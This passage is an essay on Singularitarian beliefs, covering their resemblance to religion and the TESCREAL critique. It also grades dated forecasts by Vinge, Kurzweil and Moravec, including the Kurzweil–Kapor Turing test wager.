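Yudkowsky anticipated the comparison with religion. He had a rule that the Singularity had to be a natural event brought about by technology, and he insisted that the *Principles* were "not articles of faith". He wrote that Singularitarians were not "sitting in a circle chanting over a computer".

But he also wrote that people who imagine the most intelligent being they can will start to reshape themselves "in that entity's image". He no longer felt the ordinary guilt of living comfortably while others suffer, because he was working to end all suffering permanently. People have long found these things in religion. The rule about natural causes applies only to how the Singularity is to happen, not to what believing in it does for the believer.

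Some transhumanists worried that the movement resembled a religion. Treder (2009), in *Singing the Singularity*, warned that enthusiasts must be aware of the "obvious parallels" with Christian millenarians, who expect Christ's thousand-year reign. He feared that people who expected a superintelligence to end poverty and war would neglect those problems now. A commenter protested that Treder had taken his definition of the movement from something Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and had since disowned. Another answered that Kurzweil's readers outnumbered the institute's followers by perhaps ten thousand to one, and compared the institute's defenders to a Rosicrucian complaining that Richard Dawkins had ignored Rosicrucians when he attacked Christianity. Both had a point, since the first was describing the institute's followers and the second Kurzweil's readers.

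Kurzweil's audience was respectful. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of transhumanism, compared his appearance at that year's Summit to a king coming down after the play to give his judgement. But it also reported that when a few people tried to start a standing ovation, nobody joined in.

### Resemblance and truth

Sociologists could judge whether the movement resembled a religion by studying how members treated dissent, whom they obeyed, what they gave up for the cause and how they reacted when a prediction failed. Their findings would not show whether machines will become far more intelligent than people.

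Religious groups also revise their predicted dates, so doing so does not settle the sociological question of whether Singularitarianism was a religion. The American followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by March 1844, and when he did not, many of them settled on October. The reasons people changed their minds, and what they had to give up, are more revealing. Kurzweil has kept his main dates of 2029 and 2045. Yudkowsky gave up his belief that a superintelligence would naturally be good after working through an argument that he found very unwelcome, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking. Still, he went on expecting a machine to end the world as people know it, so a sociologist could reply that his belief remained apocalyptic even though it no longer promised salvation.

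None of this shows whether he is right. When Horgan asked him why the charge of escapism was wrong, Yudkowsky replied: "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." Some people will be escapists whatever the truth about computers, he argued, so finding escapists among the believers is only weak evidence. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

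new odds = old odds × P(fervour | claim true) / P(fervour | claim false)

Suppose the claim had a 90 per cent chance of attracting fervent believers if it were true and a 95 per cent chance if it were false. Finding such believers would then lower the odds that it is true by only about 5 per cent.

The resemblance to religion matters more to anyone who relies on the believers' word. A person who expects the Singularity only because clever people seem sure of it should become less confident on learning that the same people hope it will save their lives. The resemblance is also a reason to check the arguments carefully, since a familiar kind of story can seem more plausible than it is, but it is no substitute for checking them. Yudkowsky compared the situation to a fear of goblins in the closet, where the sensible response is to open the door and look. Among other things, he looked at computer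 chess, where programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. That is evidence against a barrier at the human level, though only in one narrow skill.

### TESCREAL

The newest form of the charge comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to share some of the views they now attack. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute. It covers seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (which also looks forward to posthumans spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect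 the distant future.

In their 2024 paper on the bundle, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among the people building AGI, who use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can develop safety procedures for those. Torres has also called the bundle a "secular religion" whose believers intend to make their own heaven.

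Part of this history is accurate. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Several of the seven movements, including Singularitarianism, transhumanism and Extropianism, are also related by descent. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some AI ethicists think these ideologies undermine the intellectual legitimacy of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That conclusion needs a further argument about the research itself, because ancestry can explain why people took up a question but doesn't show that they answered it wrongly.

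In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label “TESCREAL” has some merit. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it have blood on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

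Brennan argues that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. Brennan also finds the comparison to religion unconvincing, since atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world at least since the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. In response to the charge of neglecting the present, Brennan points out that Open Philanthropy and other large effective altruist funders pay for work that helps people alive now as well as work on the distant future. This answers Treder's worry about those donors, but not about people who were simply waiting for the Singularity.

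Brennan overreaches in turn by accusing Torres of rejecting all technological progress. The accusation rests on a few sweeping sentences Torres wrote about halting innovation, and Brennan concedes that Torres may have overstated the point.

The label is also a poor guide to the policies people want. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is.

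## Which of the dated predictions came true?

The speakers' forecasts about computing power and language were much more accurate than those about medicine, nanotechnology and household robots. The most important dates have yet to come. Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence runs to 2030, and Kurzweil expects machines to equal people in 2029. The critics made fewer dated predictions, and some of those have also proved wrong.

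| Who and when | Prediction | Test | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965; quoted by Vinge in 1993 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | It surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity | False |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 or after 2030 | A mind more intelligent than any human's | Right about 2005; four years left |
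| Most of a 1992 workshop, reported by Vinge | Computers match the brain's raw power between 2002 and 2032 | 10¹⁶ calculations a second, Kurzweil's estimate | True in 2011, if the estimate is right |
| Moravec, 2000 | A robot vacuum cleaner before 2010 that maps the house and empties itself | The public can buy one | Late: mapping became common after 2010, and self-emptying later still |
| Moravec, 2000 | "Universal" household robots from about 2010 | One machine does many chores unaided | False |
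| Kurzweil, 2005 | A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2013, or 2010 on Japan's plans | Speed on a standard benchmark | True in 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 of computing equals a brain by 2020 | 10¹⁶ calculations a second | False |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Phones routinely translate speech by the end of the 2010s | Ordinary phones do it | True |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Displays that project onto the retina are everywhere by the early 2010s | Ordinary people use them | False |
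| Kurzweil, 2005 | Medicine overcomes cancer, heart disease and diabetes by about 2020 | They stop being major killers | False |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Detailed models of every brain region in the 2020s | The models behave like the regions | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Nanobots in people's blood and brains by 2029 | Doctors use them | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and later | Human-level AI by 2029 | A strict Turing test | Open |
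| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity in 2045 | None agreed | Open |
| Kapor, 2002 | No machine passes that test by the end of 2029 | The same test | Open |
| Huebner, 2005 | Innovation per person falls below its Dark Ages peak by 2024 | Important inventions per head | False |
| Hofstadter, 2006 | Thinking machines are unlikely for a century or two | Machines match human thought | He abandoned it in 2023 |
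| Modis | The next great milestone comes around 2033 | His own judgement | Open, though AI may count already |

### Has greater-than-human intelligence arrived?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been unproved since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

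AI has improved quickly across many other subjects. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best model scored 8 per cent when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in January 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 74 per cent with tools. AI agents also often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

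The same systems can be poor at judging which work is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model matched expert judgments 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers estimated that a human would reach 77. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

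No machine yet meets Good's definition, which requires a machine to beat people at everything. Vinge's prediction is harder to judge because he also counted people who work so closely with computers that the pair is superhumanly intelligent. Alpöge and Claude together did something no unaided person had managed. But Vinge presumably meant something more general than a mathematician with a very good assistant, because he expected the human era to end shortly after such minds appeared.

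Vinge also predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years of his talk, or by March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month. On a generous reading, the means existed by then, since today's models descend from the methods used to build GPT-4, but nobody had yet used them to build a superhuman mind.

Vinge described the lead-up to superhuman machines more accurately than he predicted their date. He expected automation to move into higher and higher-level jobs, and sceptics to get good press until computers were as powerful as a brain. He thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". Language models developed in a similar way, as some of their abilities surprised the people who trained them.

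Kurzweil still stood by his dates in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu). He now expects people to become up to a million times more intelligent by merging with AI, down from the billion he used to predict. In November 2026, he said in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* that putting language and purpose inside a machine had "already been done".

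### Computers, brains and blood cells

Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast was one of his best. He projected that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2013, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Japan had just announced two projects to reach that speed by 2010. Japan's K computer passed it in November 2011, a little later than Japan had planned but well before Kurzweil's date. The first machine a hundred times faster came in 2022.

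Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate about the computing power an ordinary buyer could afford. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that by 2019 the price of a good personal computer would buy the computing power of a brain, which it put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this figure with the speed of an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and found the computer about a thousand times too slow. That comparison is a little harsh, because Apple's machines were an expensive way to buy raw speed. Someone who spent $6,000 on graphics cards that year could have come within a factor of about 200 of the predicted speed. In 2025 a $2,000 card did about 10¹⁴ ordinary calculations a second, about a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure for a brain. Cards run faster with the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can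 use, but they still fall short of that figure.

One of Kurzweil's hardware forecasts came true in name only. He told the Council that, according to the industry's roadmap, chips would have five-nanometre features by 2020, and that these chips would equal a human brain. Phones with "5 nm" chips went on sale in 2020, but by then manufacturers used the number to name a generation of chips, and it no longer measured any part of them. The chips were also far below his figure for a brain.

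Brain science has moved much more slowly than computing. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is not yet a working model. In 2002 Kurzweil called it a "conservative expectation" that within 20 to 25 years doctors could send scanners the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. That period ends in 2027, and nobody is close to doing it.

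Engineers have made progress with very small robots, but the robots are still too large. In December 2025, teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced swimming robots with their own sensors and computers. These robots are about 0.3 millimetres long, roughly forty times the diameter of a red blood cell, and were not built for the bloodstream.

The medical forecasts failed most clearly. Kurzweil told the Council that over the next 15 years medicine would overcome cancer, heart disease, diabetes and the other diseases that kill 95 per cent of people. Cancer and heart disease are still the leading causes of death in the United States, though treatments have improved a good deal since 2005. He had also written in 2001 that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, and by 2016 he had moved that date to 2029. In *Futurist predictions*,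 an essay that grades well-known forecasters, Luu points out that Kurzweil assumed life expectancy was already rising by "almost a half a year" annually, when the American figure was about 0.2 years.

Kurzweil correctly predicted that weapons would become smaller and more autonomous, as they have in the war in Ukraine, but he expected the change too soon. When a member of the Council asked about Congress's goal that a third of the Army's vehicles be unmanned by 2015, Kurzweil thought the change would come faster than officially planned. The Army missed the goal. He also thought the Joint Strike Fighter would be the last very expensive fighter with a pilot, but in 2025 the United States ordered a new piloted fighter, the F-47.

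### Why the vacuum cleaner came first

Moravec's prediction about robot vacuum cleaners was close. Around 2010, several companies sold or announced machines that mapped rooms, and in 2018 iRobot introduced a Roomba that both mapped the house and emptied itself. He did not foresee that customers would buy a robot without a map. The original Roomba of 2002 wandered around and changed direction when it bumped into furniture, and iRobot sold millions of machines that worked this way. The company did not add a visual map until 2015.

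Moravec expected factory vehicles to use three-dimensional maps by about 2005, which would let ordinary workers teach them new routes, and he co-founded Seegrid to build them. In many of its warehouses, Amazon took the easier approach of adapting the building to the robots, which find their way by reading codes on the floor. Amazon had a million robots at work by 2025.

A private house does not allow that solution, which helps to explain why the next step has taken so long. Moravec expected the first universal robots as soon as 2010, and robots that learned from experience about ten years later. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot, but it planned to have people operate the machine remotely for chores it had not learned. A popular test of a useful household robot asks it to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Traders on Manifold,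 a prediction site that uses play money, gave this only a 39 per cent chance of happening before 2029, in a market listed beside *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

A machine could therefore help prove the Riemann hypothesis before one could reliably tidy a kitchen. Moravec had long argued that the skills people find effortless are the hardest to give a machine, so this order would not have surprised him, but he did not allow for it in his predicted dates.

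### How Kurzweil scored

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009 and another for 2019. Kurzweil (2010) graded the 2009 list himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, which gave a success rate of 86 per cent that others have often repeated.

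Independent graders were much less impressed. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group of volunteers on the website Youtopia also marked them. In a further exercise in 2020, 34 volunteers marked 105 statements about 2019 and were told to judge them by the world as it was that year.

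| Graders | Predictions for | True or weakly true | Undecided or partly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7 per cent of them accurate, a lower score still. He graded alone and used a different list, so his figure is not directly comparable with the others, but it shows how much the score depends on who chooses the predictions and how strictly they grade them.

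Much of the disagreement is about what Kurzweil's words meant. For example, he predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. He counted this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and pinned music players to their blouses. Most readers would probably not call a phone in a pocket "embedded in clothing".

He had a better answer to critics who marked him wrong on displays that project images onto the eye. Such displays existed in 2009, and his book had not claimed that they would be common. But in 2005 he told the Council that they would be "ubiquitous" early in the next decade, so this defence works only for the book. He was also right that a forecast for a whole decade deserves some leeway. Apps that translated speech reached phones in the second half of 2009, and a few months should not count against him. But he also counted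 predictions that were still a few years away as "essentially correct".

The independent scores also have problems. One of Armstrong's volunteers noticed that Kurzweil had predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and, in the next sentence, conventional local roads. The volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, so a failed forecast earned half marks. A forecaster can also score well by making easy predictions. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, mostly for betting against other people's rash predictions.

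Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record. That seems fair for the 2009 predictions, since many were specific and far from obvious in 1999. The predictions for 2019 are harder to defend. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, and they marked all five false. His predictions about virtual reality were especially inaccurate.

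### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, the most important date in his predictions. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stake at $20,000. They made the wager on Long Bets, a public register set up by the Long Now Foundation where anyone who makes a grand prediction can face a challenge, as Wired explained when it announced the first wagers that May. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

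In 2002 Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning *Jeopardy!*, as IBM's Watson did nine years later. He thought conversation was different because it can touch on anything in human life. He argued that people learn mainly through their bodies, senses and feelings, and that most of what they learn this way is never written down. A clever judge would therefore be able to spot a machine that had only read books. He also suspected that computers look smarter to people with a low opinion of human beings.

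Kurzweil relied on his plan to copy the brain's methods. He argued that once a machine had mastered basic language, it could read all human literature and millions of websites. He believed no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could pass a properly designed test.

The rules are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out a trial with three judges, one computer and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews each of the four by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all. The candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer must do two things:

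- It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

Because of the ranking requirement, even a machine that imitated people perfectly could easily fail a trial. If the judges could only guess, and each ranked the four at random and called the lowest one a machine, the computer would fool at least two judges 84 per cent of the time (27 times in 32) but rank high enough only 56 per cent of the time (9 times in 16). A session has at least three trials, and the rules do not make clear how many the machine has to pass. If one is enough, a perfect imitation would succeed in about 92 per cent of three-trial sessions.

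Kurzweil expected people to claim too early that a machine had passed the Turing test. *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed* quotes his prediction that knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", would debunk the early claims. Years later, in June 2014, newspapers reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test by posing as a 13-year-old boy writing in his second language. Kurzweil had much to gain by agreeing, but he talked to the program, posted the transcript and rejected the claim, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

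Language models have since done far better. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, then say which was human. People chose GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it had been told to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The study appeared in a leading scientific journal in May 2026, and by then GPT-5 had also passed a version of the test, according to Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*.

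These results favour Kurzweil, but they do not decide the bet. Each of the wager's interviews lasts two hours, 24 times as long as one of these tests, and a judge can use the time to look for contradictions or return to an earlier subject. Expert judges might not improve Kapor's chances. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses Jones and Bergen's conversations, notes that people who knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them. Nobody has yet tested, under the wager's rules, whether experts would do better with two hours.

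The bet remains open. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85 per cent in Kurzweil's favour. Traders on Manifold gave him 60 per cent. Their market counts only the foundation's official test, so they also have to allow for the chance that nobody organises one properly or enters a suitable machine.

Companies train their models to admit that they are AI, and commenters on Manifold's *AGI When?* argue that an honest model could fail the Turing test for this reason alone. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge research centre, observes that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Settling the 2002 bet may therefore require someone to build a machine that pretends to be human mainly for that purpose.

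### Right dates and wrong reasons

Kurzweil was most accurate about what computers would be able to do, and least accurate about changes to bodies or habits. A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed the same pattern in 2020. Several of the software predictions, such as reliable speech recognition and translation in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. The commenter doubted that anyone could have foreseen them in 1999 by extending the methods of the time, so Kurzweil deserves some credit for expecting them.

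Software has an advantage over the other technologies because a company can improve a program and send it to a billion people the same day. A new drug needs years of trials, and a household robot has to work in every house. The obstacle for virtual reality was that most people did not want to wear a headset. Forecasters who extrapolate from what is technically possible can easily overlook whether anyone will buy it.

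Some predictions came true for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most teaching and most meetings would be remote. Both claims were false that year and came true a few months later, when the pandemic closed schools and offices and people had to use technology that had been good enough for some time.

Solar panels became extremely cheap within 20 years, as Kurzweil had told the Council they would, but without the nanotechnology he was counting on. Prices fell because manufacturers made ordinary silicon panels in enormous numbers and learned to make them for less. A company that had invested in his nano-engineered panels would probably have lost its money.

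His date for human-level AI may turn out the same way. He expected it to come from cheap hardware and a copied brain, but the companies that build the leading models have used neither. He did foresee that machines would learn by reading, but he thought they would need to master language first, whereas today's models learned language by reading.

Kurzweil maintained for decades that machines would approach human abilities once they had roughly as much computing as a brain, when many experts thought the amount of computing was irrelevant. This part of his reasoning has held up well. He estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which comes to about 10²⁵ in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that to train GPT-4, the model that convinced many people, Hofstadter among them, that machines might soon rival human thought. The match is partly luck, since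 training a network is very different from living a life.

Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge looks weaker than it did in 2002, because models trained mostly on text can produce convincing text about hunger, grief or a cold swim. People had evidently written down more of their experience than he thought. He could still win the bet in 2029 if the models identify themselves as machines, but that would not support his theory of how people learn.
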